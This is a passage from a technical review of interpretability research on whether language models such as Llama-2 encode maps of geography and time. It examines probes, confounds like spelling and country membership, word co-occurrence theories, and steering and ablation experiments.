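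Larger models also have longer activation vectors, which might help a probe even if they encode no more geography. Godey and colleagues tested this by joining each vector to a copy of itself, which slightly lowered the scores. But a copy adds no new directions for the probe to use, so this test could hardly have detected such an effect. Barenholtz instead reduced every model's activations to the 300 directions in which they varied most. Llama-2-7b still scored 0.86 for latitude and 0.87 for longitude, against 0.74 and 0.78 for Pythia-2.8b. Vector length therefore explains little of the difference between these two models.

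The maps are also more accurate in some parts of the world than in others. In Godey and colleagues' study, errors were smallest around the latitudes of Europe and North America and large in South America, South Asia and Oceania. They measured how unequal the errors were between countries with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality and which here is 0 when all countries have the same error. The coefficient rose with model size, and they conclude that larger models are more geographically biased.

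Errors still fell on every continent as models got larger. The Gini coefficient can rise even when all errors fall, because it measures gaps relative to the average error. If one country's error falls from 100 to 50 and another's from 400 to 350, the gap between them stays at 300, but the coefficient rises from 0.30 to 0.375.

Godey and colleagues looked for the cause in the Pile, Pythia's training data. They counted country names in 3.5 million of its documents and found that places in frequently mentioned countries had smaller errors. The correlation was mild, and for the smallest model it was not significant. The population of a place made no difference. The accuracy of the map may therefore depend partly on how much people write about a country.

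Some of the error in Oceania may come from the probe rather than the model. Longitude jumps from 180 to −180 in the Pacific, so the longitudes of Fiji (about 178) and Samoa (about −172) differ by 350, although the islands are only about 10 degrees apart. A linear probe can place both correctly only if their activations are very different, but we would expect a good internal map to give neighbouring islands similar activations. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026), which estimates coordinates from text-embedding models, treats the loop in longitude as a separate problem for this reason.

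### What a name gives away

A place name often contains clues to its location. An ending such as "-ville" or "-grad" suggests a language, and about a quarter of the names in the world dataset originally included a state or province. Gurnee and Tegmark moved the state or province to the front, as in "Iowa's Dallas County", so that the probe would not read the activation at its token. But it is still in the input, and attention can carry information about it to the last token, where the probe reads.

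Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how far such clues go by predicting coordinates from counts of the two- to four-character sequences in each name, without a language model. This reached an R² of 0.61 for the world, 0.46 for the United States and 0.33 for New York. Garg treats these scores as a floor and calculates how much of the remaining range a probe covers:

share = (R² − floor) / (1 − floor).

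For Llama-2-70b, the share is (0.911 − 0.61) / 0.39, or 0.77, on the world list and 0.75 on the US list. Spelling therefore explains a good deal of the raw scores, but the activations also contain much information about location that spelling doesn't provide.

New York differs in that the 70B model's score of 0.36 is within the 95% confidence interval for the floor (0.29 to 0.37), and the 7B model's score of 0.22 is below it. Based on the 70B model's lead on this list, Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that sufficiently large models could eventually form detailed spatial models of individual cities. As Garg points out, these scores could reflect either a map of the city or borough names and numbers in the text.

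### The country-membership objection

Gurnee and Tegmark raise a more fundamental objection themselves. Suppose that a network has a separate direction for each country, and that a place's activation is 1 along the direction for its own country and 0 along the others. Here are six cities with their latitudes in whole degrees:

| City | In Norway | In Italy | In Egypt | True latitude | Predicted latitude |
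|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tromsø | 1 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 65 |
| Oslo | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 65 |
| Milan | 0 | 1 | 0 | 45 | 41.5 |
| Palermo | 0 | 1 | 0 | 38 | 41.5 |
| Alexandria | 0 | 0 | 1 | 31 | 27.5 |
| Aswan | 0 | 0 | 1 | 24 | 27.5 |

The best linear probe weights each feature by the average latitude of the country's cities:

latitude = 65 × (in Norway) + 41.5 × (in Italy) + 27.5 × (in Egypt).

On these six cities, R² is 1 − 99/1,535, or about 0.94. Yet nothing in the network makes Norway closer to Italy than to Egypt. The probe would have fitted just as well if the researcher had swapped the latitudes of Norway and Egypt. All the geography is in the three weights, which come from the true latitudes the researcher supplied.

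The shuffling control that Liétard and colleagues used would not reveal this. After coordinates are shuffled among individual cities, cities in the same country are no longer close together, so a probe does badly on the shuffled coordinates even if the network represents only country membership.

The effect is just as strong on the real list. Barenholtz calculated the score of a predictor that takes a place's country as input and outputs the average position of that country's training places. It scores 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any Llama-2 model. A linear probe could therefore produce an excellent world map from the activations of a network that encodes no information about a place's location except its country.

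To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out, then used them to predict the locations of that country's towns and landmarks. They scored the predictions by proximity error. Rome's proximity error, for example, is the fraction of all places whose predicted positions are closer to the real Rome than Rome's own predicted position is. A perfect prediction scores 0, and random predictions score 0.5. They chose this measure because an error of 500 kilometres matters more on the crowded east coast of the United States than in Siberia.

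For Llama-2-70b, leaving out the country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164. Leaving out US states raised it from 0.121 to 0.188, and leaving out New York boroughs raised it from 0.262 to 0.433, which is close to random.

A score of 0.5 is a lenient standard for this test. A probe that relied only on country membership would have no weight for a country missing from its training data, so it would put all of that country's places at one default point near the average of that data. If places were spread evenly along a line and the probe placed all the others correctly, always predicting the midpoint would score 0.375. The score of 0.164 is still much better than that, so the activations for places in different countries must share something that tracks location.

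When a country was left out of the training data, the probes tended to put it in the right position relative to the rest of the world, but not at the right coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features and that the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude. They call it weak because the model might just have features for which country a place is in and which larger or overlapping regions it belongs to. If it had a "Nordic" feature, for example, a probe trained on Sweden and Finland would put Norwegian towns near those countries, but not in Norway.

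Barenholtz left out whole continents, which should remove most of this help from neighbouring places. Probes on every transformer and static word embedding then did worse than always guessing the average of the true positions, with R² between −0.94 and −0.22. We would expect this if the probes had relied on regional features.

However, a model with a genuine map could also fail this test. Suppose it represented longitude as a point on a circle, which would be sensible for a globe. A linear probe fitted to places spread evenly between 20° west and 50° east would then put Tokyo, at 140° east, at about 64° east, the longitude of western Afghanistan. The probe would correctly place Tokyo east of those places but much too close to them, because it extends a straight line where the representation curves. Both explanations therefore predict large errors for regions left out when fitting the probe,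 so they are hard to distinguish with a linear probe.

Positions within countries offer another test, because they can't be inferred from country membership. Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from the predicted and true positions and correlated what remained. For the world probe on Llama-2-7b, the correlation was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. Replacing each prediction with the average prediction for its country raised R² from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude, which suggests that the scatter of points within a country on the world map is mostly error.

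The activations contain more detail than this probe extracts. About 96% of the variation in the world list is between countries, so ordering the towns within each country correctly barely improves the fit of a probe trained on the whole world. Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that country membership could linearly predict and trained a new probe on the rest. The correlations within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The US probes, whose places are all in one country, reach 0.80 even with the 7B model. The model must therefore encode something finer than country membership, though the probes may be recovering only which state or smaller region a place is in.

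Gurnee and Tegmark made a similar check for types of place. A model might represent the latitude of cities and lakes in unrelated directions, and a probe trained on both could combine them, so they left a whole type out of the probe's training data. The error for Llama-2-70b rose only from 0.113 to 0.147 on the world list. The representation is therefore largely shared between types, as it would be in a map. But features for countries would also produce this result, since a lake and a city can both be in Norway.

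They conjecture that the model has a mesh of reference points at several scales and represents each place as a combination of the nearest ones, which would be something between a map and a set of labels. If so, the dispute is partly about how the features relate to one another. Separate labels for countries don't form a map on their own, but together they do if the direction for France is closer to the direction for Spain than to the one for Japan, and the same pattern holds throughout the world.

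*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) applies a new, more flexible kind of probe to Llama-2-7b's activations for 17,381 US places. The probe searches for smooth functions of location that a weighted sum of activations can predict, rather than predicting latitude and longitude directly. Together, these functions describe a surface on which the places lie. The surface is smooth partly because the probe considers only smooth functions. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) also describes maps in language models as curved sheets, and traces them to how often the names of nearby places occur together in text.

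### Space neurons

To find out whether the model uses this information, Gurnee and Tegmark searched Llama-2 for individual neurons in the MLP layers whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe's. Such a neuron reads from or writes to roughly the part of the residual stream from which the probe decodes location. They found several whose weights, applied to the activations for place names, tracked latitude or longitude across cities, landmarks and other types of place. Nobody trained these neurons on coordinates, so their sensitivity to location cannot come from the probe.

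The researchers then held two space neurons in Llama-2-7b at zero, one at a time, while the model processed Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, they listed the ten passages where this most increased the loss, which is the penalty for giving the correct next token a low probability. For one neuron, all ten passages were about climate. In seven of them, the next token was a Köppen climate code such as "Aw" or "Am", which both stand for types of tropical climate. The largest increase in loss was 2.1, which in the usual units means the probability of the correct token fell to about an eighth of what it had been.

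For the other neuron, the next token was "Europe" in five of the ten passages, including one calling Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. In two more it was "Western" or "Southern". The other three tokens were a word fragment and two digits from years, in sentences about Portugal, the British Isles and a football stadium.

Gurnee and Tegmark call the existence of such neurons very strong evidence that the model has learned and uses spatial features. The ablations show that the two neurons affect predictions about geographical subjects, but they provide little evidence of a map. A neuron that detected tropical climates would correlate with latitude, and one that detected European subjects would correlate with both coordinates. Removing either neuron would cause the observed damage to predictions, even if the network had no representation of distance. Gurnee and Tegmark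 also selected the passages by the size of the effect and report no comparison with ablations of random neurons.

A better test would change a neuron's value and check whether the model's answer about a place's location shifts in the expected direction. Gurnee and Tegmark ran a similar test for time. When they fixed the value of one neuron, the model changed its prediction of the decade in which a song, film or book came out. They report no equivalent experiment for space. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, later intervened on spatial representations in two smaller models.

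### Newer models

Much of the recent work on these maps reanalyses Llama-2, a model from 2023, rather than repeating the experiment on its successors. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) probed the newer models gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, but for a different purpose. They tested whether a model that learns to describe some parts of a city can describe the parts in between, and whether the form in which it receives the location matters.

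The researchers extracted more than 220,000 short descriptions each for Los Angeles and London from Airbnb listings. A typical one is "Five-minute walk from the beach". They divided each city into a grid, withheld a fifth of the squares, and trained the models to produce a description from a location. Some versions received the coordinates as text, and others as a vector that changes smoothly with position.

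In the withheld squares, the smooth vector usually worked better. For gpt-oss-20b in Los Angeles, the generated descriptions scored 0.552 for similarity to the real ones, compared with 0.533 for coordinates as text and 0.521 for copying descriptions from the four nearest training locations. The differences are small, but they suggest the models learned something about the city beyond the individual listings.

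Chu and colleagues also gave the models descriptions, asked for the coordinates, and trained a probe on the activations just before the answer. The probe's error was lower in all the tuned models than in the originals, and usually fell towards the last layers. They see this as evidence that the tuned models organise their geographic knowledge as a continuous field.

The probing result is weaker evidence for such a field than the descriptions of withheld squares. The probes were nonlinear, so some of the computation that turned activations into positions may have happened in the probes rather than in the model. The researchers also tested the probes on a random part of the data used to tune the models, rather than on the withheld squares. A single listing yields several descriptions with the same coordinates, so a random split can put some of them in the probe's training set and others in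 its test set. A model that had memorised which phrases belong to the same listing could therefore do well without representing how the listings are arranged.

The results also do not show that maps arise from ordinary text, because the tuned models had learned from explicit coordinates. The original models did poorly, but the test was difficult because a statement like "A convenience store is nearby" does not identify a place, unlike most of the names used in the earlier studies.

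*Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) tests more directly what models can learn from text alone. It trains models, including Llama-3.2-1B, on descriptions of how places relate to their surroundings. A linear probe could recover the places' coordinates, though a nonlinear one was more accurate. A linear probe on the activations of two places predicted the distance between them poorly, with an R² of 0.20. This is not evidence against a map. Distance is not a weighted sum of coordinates, so a linear probe would struggle to calculate it even from the exact latitudes and longitudes of both places.

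Outside researchers cannot read the activations of many commercial models, so they have to rely on the models' answers. *GPSBench* (2026) tested whether 14 models could name the place at given coordinates. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of them, named the right country 96.5% of the time, the right province 72.9% and the right city 23.0%. GPT-5.1 scored 81.1%, 61.2% and 12.9%. Naming the exact city is a strict test, but the drop in accuracy from country to city resembles what Barenholtz found in the activations of Llama-2, where the country was usually right but the position within it was not.

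## How much word statistics alone explain

Liétard and colleagues found that Word2Vec placed cities about as well as early transformers did. If counts of which words appear together already contain a map, then finding one in a language model's activations is weak evidence about what the rest of the network has learned. How much is left to explain depends on how good the map in the counts is and why it is there.

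### Cities from word counts

Psychologists recovered geographical information from word counts long before large language models existed. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, used newspaper texts to compare the 50 largest cities in the United States. Their method, latent semantic analysis, counts how often each word occurs in each document and compresses the resulting table, so that words with similar contexts get similar vectors. They then used multidimensional scaling to arrange the cities on a plane, placing those with similar vectors close together. These positions correlated with the cities' real longitudes and latitudes. They got the same result with a simpler method, counting how often city names occurred together.

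The method even works for fictional places. Louwerse and Benesh, in *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (2012), used co-occurrences in *The Hobbit* and *The Lord of the Rings* to predict the longitude and latitude of cities in Middle Earth. Novels seldom state coordinates, so the information must come mostly from which places are mentioned together. Avery, Goldstone and Jones, in *Reconstructing Maps from Text* (2020), call such results surprising because these word models notoriously lack perceptual grounding.

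A layout of this kind has no compass. From a table of distances between towns, one can draw a map of the towns, but the drawing may be upside down or a mirror image. Gatti, Marelli and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations*, point out that the earlier studies recovered only such relative positions. To get absolute ones, they compared cities with the words for the compass points. They took fastText vectors for 25 European capitals in eight languages and calculated

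linguistic latitude = cos(city, North) − cos(city, South),

where cos is the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Linguistic longitude uses East and West in the same way.

Both measures rose with the real coordinates, but real latitude accounted for only 24% of the variation in linguistic latitude, and real longitude for only 10% of the variation in linguistic longitude. "East" and "West" also have a political sense in Europe, which may have added noise to the longitude measure. These scores are not comparable with a probe's R², because a probe's directions are chosen to best fit the coordinates, whereas Gatti and colleagues fixed theirs in advance by the meaning of four words.

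Gatti and colleagues also tested people. In one experiment, 43 Italian students saw the names of two Italian cities and chose the more northerly one. The real difference in latitude better predicted whether they were right, but the linguistic difference was slightly better at predicting how fast they answered. In another experiment, participants saw a dot on a map of Italy and chose which of two cities it marked. The researchers report that language accounted for distortions in people's judgements even when they could see the map.

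### Static embeddings on the Llama-2 places

Barenholtz tested static word embeddings on the same world places that Gurnee and Tegmark had used for Llama-2, with the same held-out places and the same kind of probe. Each place's vector was the average of the vectors for the words in its name. R² was 0.50 for GloVe, 0.56 for Word2Vec and 0.59 for fastText, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 for the Llama-2 models. Garg's counts of letter sequences did at least as well as the static embeddings, with an R² of 0.61. Averaged word vectors may therefore reveal little more about a place than the language its name comes from.

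Averaging puts the static embeddings at a disadvantage, because "Paris" has the same vector whether it refers to the city in Texas or the one in France. Barenholtz therefore added Wikipedia2Vec, which also has a vector for each Wikipedia article. It learns an article's vector from the words around links to it and from the articles it is linked with. The table covers the roughly 6,000 held-out places that have an article vector.

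| Source of the vectors | R², latitude | R², longitude | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of the words in the name | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 km |
| fastText, average of the words in the name | 0.59 | 0.62 | 3,038 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of the words in the name | 0.61 | 0.66 | 2,879 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article vector | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8b | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 km |
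| Llama-2-7b | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 km |

Barenholtz concludes that the article vectors match Pythia-2.8b. They match on R², but Pythia's median error is half as large. Because R² depends on squared errors, placing a few locations on the wrong continent can cancel out many small improvements. Pythia probably makes more of these large errors.

The article vectors also have advantages that a transformer lacks. Each one belongs to a single place, so there is no ambiguity to resolve, and the list of places comes from Wikipedia. A town's article usually links to its district and country, so some of the geography in these vectors may come from links rather than words. Barenholtz acknowledges the first two advantages and presents the result as an existence proof that fixed associations are enough for most of the probe's performance once the right place is given.

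Llama-2-7b's starting vectors, averaged over the tokens of each name, score 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, about as well as the static embeddings. The remaining 0.3 or so must come from the layers above. Most of the gain over the static embeddings comes from putting places in the right country, which richer word associations could also do.

To find out what information a probe might use in the static vectors, Barenholtz tested whether the similarity of about 16,000 common words to place names varied with latitude or longitude. Eastern place names were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and western ones to American universities such as Purdue. Southern place names were closer to "dengue". None of these words specifies a location, but their similarity to place names had correlations of up to 0.45 with the coordinates. Removing the directions that country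 names span lowered R² by about 0.09, more than removing those of comparable random words, but most of the signal remained.

Barenholtz also removed from Llama-2-7b's activations everything that a linear map could predict from the static vectors. This took out a third or less of the variance, but R² fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Removing the same amount of variance in random directions changed almost nothing. But the static vectors and the activations both encode which country a place is in, and removing that information would lower R² sharply however the model had learned it. The drop therefore doesn't show that the model's map is mostly word statistics.

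### Why word counts contain a map

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Dhruva Karkada and colleagues derive the shape of these maps from the counts. They start with a table that has a row and a column for every word in the vocabulary. The entry for words i and j is approximately

M(i, j) = log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ],

where P(i, j) is the probability of finding the two words near each other and P(i) and P(j) are their separate frequencies. The entry is positive if the words appear together more often than chance would produce, zero if they are unrelated and negative if they avoid each other.

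Earlier work by Karkada and colleagues showed that word2vec and similar methods learn, to a good approximation, the strongest patterns in this table. A pattern is a list of numbers, one for each word, that keeps its shape when the table acts on it. If we multiply each row of the table by the list, entry by entry, and add up the products, the totals are the same list multiplied by a constant λ. In linear algebra, the list is an eigenvector and λ its eigenvalue. The vector for a word then has one entry for each pattern:

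entry = √λ × (the word's value in the pattern).

An embedding with 300 dimensions keeps the 300 patterns with the largest λ. (Some λ are negative; the formula then uses their size.)

The next step is to assume that, for words on a continuum such as the months, the association between two words depends only on how far apart they are. January and March would then be as strongly associated as June and August. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry. The counts for months in the English Wikipedia fit it well, with associations falling off roughly exponentially as the gap grows.

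For a cycle of evenly spaced words, symmetry alone determines the patterns. Each row of the table is the row above shifted by one place, and the patterns that keep their shape under such a table are sines and cosines. Take an invented table in which a month's association with itself is 1 and halves with every month of separation, so that it is 0.5 for neighbours, 0.25 at two months and 0.016 at six. Now give each month the cosine of its angle on a clock face with twelve hours, starting with January at 0°. January has the value 1, February and December 0.87, April and October 0, and July −1. When we multiply January's row by these values and add, we get

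1 × 1 + 2 × (0.5 × 0.87) + 2 × (0.25 × 0.5) + … = 1.98.

April's total is 0, because March cancels May, February cancels June and so on. July's total is −1.98. Each month's total is its value in the original pattern multiplied by 1.98. The sine of the same angle is a second pattern, also with a λ of 1.98. After scaling, these two patterns give the first two coordinates of every month. The third coordinate comes from the next-strongest pattern, a cosine that completes two cycles a year and has a λ of 0.98.

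| Month | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.58 | 0 | 0.41 |
| February | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| March | 0.29 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| April | 0 | 0.58 | −0.41 |
| May | −0.29 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| June | −0.50 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| July | −0.58 | 0 | 0.41 |
| August | −0.50 | −0.29 | 0.20 |
| September | −0.29 | −0.50 | −0.20 |
| October | 0 | −0.58 | −0.41 |
| November | 0.29 | −0.50 | −0.20 |
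| December | 0.50 | −0.29 | 0.20 |

(There is also a constant pattern, which gives every month the same value and disappears when we subtract the average.)

On the first two coordinates, the months lie on a circle in calendar order, with December next to January. The third coordinate bends the circle up at January and July and down at April and October, like the rim of a saddle. Karkada and colleagues found both the circle and the saddle in embeddings trained on Wikipedia. The circle also appears in the activations of Gemma 2 2B.

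The exception was May, which sat away from its place on the circle in the static embeddings because "may" is also a verb. Unlike a fixed vector, a transformer can use context to reduce this error. In Gemma, May moved towards its proper place over successive layers when the prompt made clear that the word was a month.

### Years, coordinates and the American states

Historical years don't form a cycle, so the waves don't have to fit a whole number of times between the first year and the last. The slowest wave rises from one end of the timeline to the other, and each faster wave adds bends. Plotted on the first two coordinates, the years form an open arch, and further coordinates add ripples. The curve has kinks around the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about them that the counts for those years break the symmetry.

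Linear probes work on such vectors because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line. If a continuum runs from −1 to 1, then

x = (2/π) × (sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …).

The R² for x is 0.61 with the first wave alone, 0.83 with three waves and 0.94 with ten. On a timeline, the slowest wave alone gives an R² of almost 0.99 if associations fade slowly compared with the timeline's length, because that wave is then close to half a cycle. Karkada and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error for evenly spaced words on a cyclic continuum. When many patterns are in use, halving this limit takes about twice as many patterns on a line and four times as many on a two-dimensional map.

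A probe can therefore decode latitude from waves, just as it can from country labels, even if the network has no separate direction for latitude. The bends in the waves may also be partly why Barenholtz's probes failed on continents left out of the training data.

The evidence for places is weaker than for months and years. For months and years, Karkada and colleagues had used the Wikipedia counts to fit the rate at which associations fade. For the names of the 48 contiguous American states, they assumed an exponential decline with distance, chose its constants by eye and visually compared the resulting patterns with those in word embeddings, a text-embedding model and Gemma. All three show values that change slowly across the country, as the theory predicts. In Gemma, however, the researchers had to set aside the strongest pattern, which distinguished states with two-token names, such as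 New York. The states are also few and often mentioned, so the test provides little evidence about the thousands of towns around the world whose names appear in text far less often.

They did not test colour, which appears in the paper only as an example from other people's research. The theory would predict a hue circle if the association between two colour words depended only on their distance around the colour wheel, but that may not be true. Red and green are far apart on the wheel, yet people often write about them together when describing Christmas or traffic lights. The word-pair counts that Abdou and colleagues used as a baseline contained some of the arrangement of colours, but matched CIELAB only weakly.

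### Removing the links between months

The months still formed a circle in the right order when Karkada and colleagues set to zero the 144 entries of the table that link one month with another, although the theory seems to make the circle depend on those entries. They changed the table so that each pair of months appeared together exactly as often as chance would produce, then computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The paper's abstract says that the circle survives the removal of every sentence in which two months occur together, but the researchers did not delete sentences, which would also have changed how often each month appears with other words. They cite an earlier study that did delete sentences, but it tested word analogies such as king and queen rather than months.

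The circle remains because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" appears more often near "August". Even if "December" and "January" never appeared together, both would appear near "ski", which would make their vectors similar. Karkada and colleagues rebuilt the circle from a table of only the twelve months and ten seasonal words, with the links between months still set to zero. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in the wrong order.

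They explain this with a latent variable, a quantity that affects the text without appearing in it. Here it is the time of year, t. Suppose each word i has its own season tᵢ and is more common than usual around that time:

P(i at time t) = P(i) × [1 + g(t − tᵢ)],

where g is highest at zero and averages zero over the year. Averaging over all times gives

P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) × [1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)],

where K depends only on the gap between the two words' seasons. The symmetry that the first derivation assumed is now a consequence. It also holds for every seasonal word, so the seasonal patterns in the table are very strong, and changing 144 entries out of 625 million barely affects them. The length of the vectors matters here. A vector with 1,000 entries can keep only the strongest patterns, and these are the ones that many words share. In the simplest version of the theory, vectors long enough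 to reproduce the entire table would reproduce the zeros as well.

The latent-variable explanation weakens Gurnee and Tegmark's contrast between a collection of correlations and a compact model of the process that generates the data. It treats the time of year as part of that process, and a method that only compresses word counts recovers the time of year because so many of the counts depend on it. The same could be true of location, since the names of rivers, dishes, currencies and politicians vary with place, but Karkada and colleagues ran the removal test only on months.

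### Distances along a curve

If concepts lie on curves, the straight-line distance between two vectors may be the wrong thing to measure. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, propose measuring along the curve instead. They treat a concept as a set of values with distances between them, such as hues around a wheel. They assume that values and vectors correspond one to one and continuously, so that a circle of values becomes a closed loop of vectors, however bent. They also assume that for nearby values, the cosine similarity of the vectors depends only on the distance between the values. They prove that lengths along the curve are then proportional to distances in the concept, even if the curve twists through many dimensions.

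For colour, Modell and colleagues took names from a survey by the web comic xkcd and ran them through OpenAI's text-embedding-large-3, a model that turns a piece of text into a single vector of 3,072 numbers. Reduced to three dimensions, the vectors formed a rough loop in the order red, purple, blue, green, yellow, orange. Modell and colleagues found it only "weakly plausible" that distances along the loop match distances around the colour wheel. They had removed colours with low saturation or high brightness, along with names that did not obviously refer to a colour and some other outliers. This leaves out greys and pastels, so the loop is evidence only about hue.

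For the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2, the order along the curve was almost perfect, but the distances did not match the number of years, because recent years were further apart than early ones. When Modell and colleagues measured each year by the logarithm of its distance from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release, the correlation rose to 0.99. On this scale, 1980 and 1990 are about three times as far apart as 1910 and 1920. However, they chose the logarithm after a linear scale had failed. Their result also conflicts with exact translation symmetry, under which all ten-year gaps in the middle of the timeline would be about the same size. The symmetry may be only approximate, or it may hold better for Wikipedia than for GPT-2's training data.

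The two groups explain the bends differently. Modell and colleagues suggest that a bent curve helps the network because later layers can then read more functions of a value with a simple weighted sum. Karkada and colleagues derive the bends as the faster waves in the counts, which would exist even if the network didn't use them. Both could be right, since a network might use a shape that it got from its data.

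### Marcus's objection and the reply

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded to Gurnee and Tegmark's paper within days. In *muddles about models*, he accepts their results but not their conclusion that language models contain "literal world models". He argues that places near each other appear in similar sentences, as Dallas and Austin do in sentences about Texas, and that older techniques had already extracted geography from this. He does not think a correlation between vectors and locations amounts to a map, and he points out that the paper's plot of the world puts dozens of cities in the Atlantic Ocean. He also quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that the system uses these positions for anything. If the model were asked how far a misplaced city is from a correctly placed one, Davis would give very long odds against its answer matching the misplaced position. He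 also notes that the decoded longitude runs in a line from −180 to 180 whose ends do not join.

Some of these criticisms apply to the probe rather than to the network. A linear probe placed some cities in the Atlantic, but Barenholtz later used a different fit to recover finer positions within countries from the same kind of activations. Longitude runs in a line because researchers trained the probe to predict it that way. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* looks directly in text embeddings for a circular representation of longitude. It reports a strong correlation (0.93) in one test, which it takes as a sign that the model may represent longitude as a circle, but a weaker result in another.

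Marcus was right that the basic finding was old. He also doubted whether large language models did better than the older techniques, but in the later comparison Llama-2-7b's typical error was about a quarter of that for averaged word vectors.

Where a representation came from does not settle what it represents. This weakens Marcus's central argument, that vectors derived from which words appear together cannot be a map. Someone who had never been to sea could draw a chart from old logbooks, and it would still be a chart if sailors could steer by it. People also learn much of their geography from language. The students in the Italian experiment answered at speeds that followed text statistics, and they still knew which cities were further north. Barenholtz, whose results best support Marcus's view, also declines to conclude that language models lack internal models of the world.

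The reply removes an argument against such models but provides no evidence for them. GloVe's vectors also contain a rough map, and nothing computes with it until a researcher attaches a probe. A language model might likewise make no use of a map in its activations. Davis's question about distances is therefore the right kind to ask, but it needs a more careful test because the position a probe decodes may not be the one the network uses. Karkada and colleagues cite studies in which language models use the geometry of their representations, for example to work out which month comes five months after November or to decide where to break a line of text, but none of these examples involves places or colours.

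## Changing the activations to see whether spatial codes are used

Davis doubted that a language model uses the positions that a probe decodes. The doubt is reasonable, because the residual stream carries forward whatever earlier layers added, even if no later layer uses it. A probe can also compute a location from features, such as country labels, that the model uses for something else.

Interventions can test for use, but what they show depends on exactly what the researchers change and on what they compare it with.

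### Steering, ablation and random directions

Steering moves an activation along a chosen direction. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which tests whether one direction controls the language a model writes in, uses the formula

h′ = h + α Δ d,

where h is the activation, d is a direction of length 1, and Δ is the average distance along d between two groups of activations. For geography, the groups might be southern and northern cities. With the strength α at 1, the edit would carry a southern city about as far along the direction as a typical northern one.

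Ablation removes the information along the direction:

h′ = h − [(h − μ) · d] d,

where μ is the average activation. Every city then has the same value along d, and everything at right angles to d stays as it was. Activation patching doesn't require a choice of direction, but the copied activations bring along everything else that differs between the two inputs.

A large enough change in any direction will disrupt a network, so *Steering the Language Axis* also adds random directions, scaled to the same length as the real edit. The activations have 2,048 entries, so a random direction is almost at right angles to d, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. Adding it disturbs the activation as much as the real edit does but barely changes the decoded property. If both edits have the same effect on the output, the property is probably not the cause.

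Random directions are a weak control, though. Changing the activations along most of them may have little effect on a network's output, even if a change along any direction the network uses would have a clear effect. A direction for another property, such as a city's population, would be a stricter control. In ablation, removing a random direction changes almost nothing, because activations usually vary very little along it. A fair control would remove a direction along which the activations vary as much as they do along d.

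The edit should also leave unrelated answers unchanged. Moving a city north should change the model's answers about the city's climate and neighbours, but not about when it was founded.

### Pushing cities towards and away from their locations

Chen and colleagues edited the activations for city names in DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion parameters), a descendant of BERT, and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion), which predicts the next word. They trained probes to predict the coordinates of cities in 100 countries. They then changed each city's activation in small steps, using the gradient of the probe's error, which gives the direction in which the error rises fastest. Subtracting the gradient moves the decoded position closer to the true one, and adding it moves the decoded position away.

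In their first experiment, they trained a separate classifier to name a city's country from the last layer's activations. The classifier's accuracy rose when they pushed earlier activations towards the true location and fell when they pushed them away, while random noise made no difference. This doesn't establish that the model uses the spatial code, because an edit to the residual stream carries through to the last layer by itself. The classifier could read the edit there even if no layer in between had used it.

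A second experiment avoids this problem by using GPT-Neo's own predictions. Chen and colleagues gave the model sentences of the form "X is located in the country of", edited the activation at the last token of the city's name at layer 12, and let the remaining layers run. Editing the activation for 80 steps towards the true location raised the model's accuracy by only 0.0018, or about two cities in a thousand, while 80 steps away from it lowered accuracy by about 0.5, to nearly zero.

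Chen and colleagues conjecture that the model was already close to its best performance, so better location information could hardly help. But the model had been getting only about half of the countries right. If its mistakes came from misplacing cities, correcting the cities' decoded positions should have fixed many of those mistakes. Some mistakes may have had other causes, such as continuing the sentence with "the" when only the country's name counted as correct.

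The two pushes also differ in size, because a push towards a target shrinks as it gets close and a push away need not. Suppose that a linear probe with a squared error is off by 5 degrees, and that each step changes the error by a tenth. After 80 steps, pushing towards the target leaves an error of 0.001 degrees, while pushing away leaves one of about 10,000 degrees, far outside the range of real coordinates. Chen and colleagues also used an error measured over the surface of the globe, which would grow less. Still, the edited activations may have been unlike any that the network normally produces, and the experiment did not compare them with random edits of the same size.

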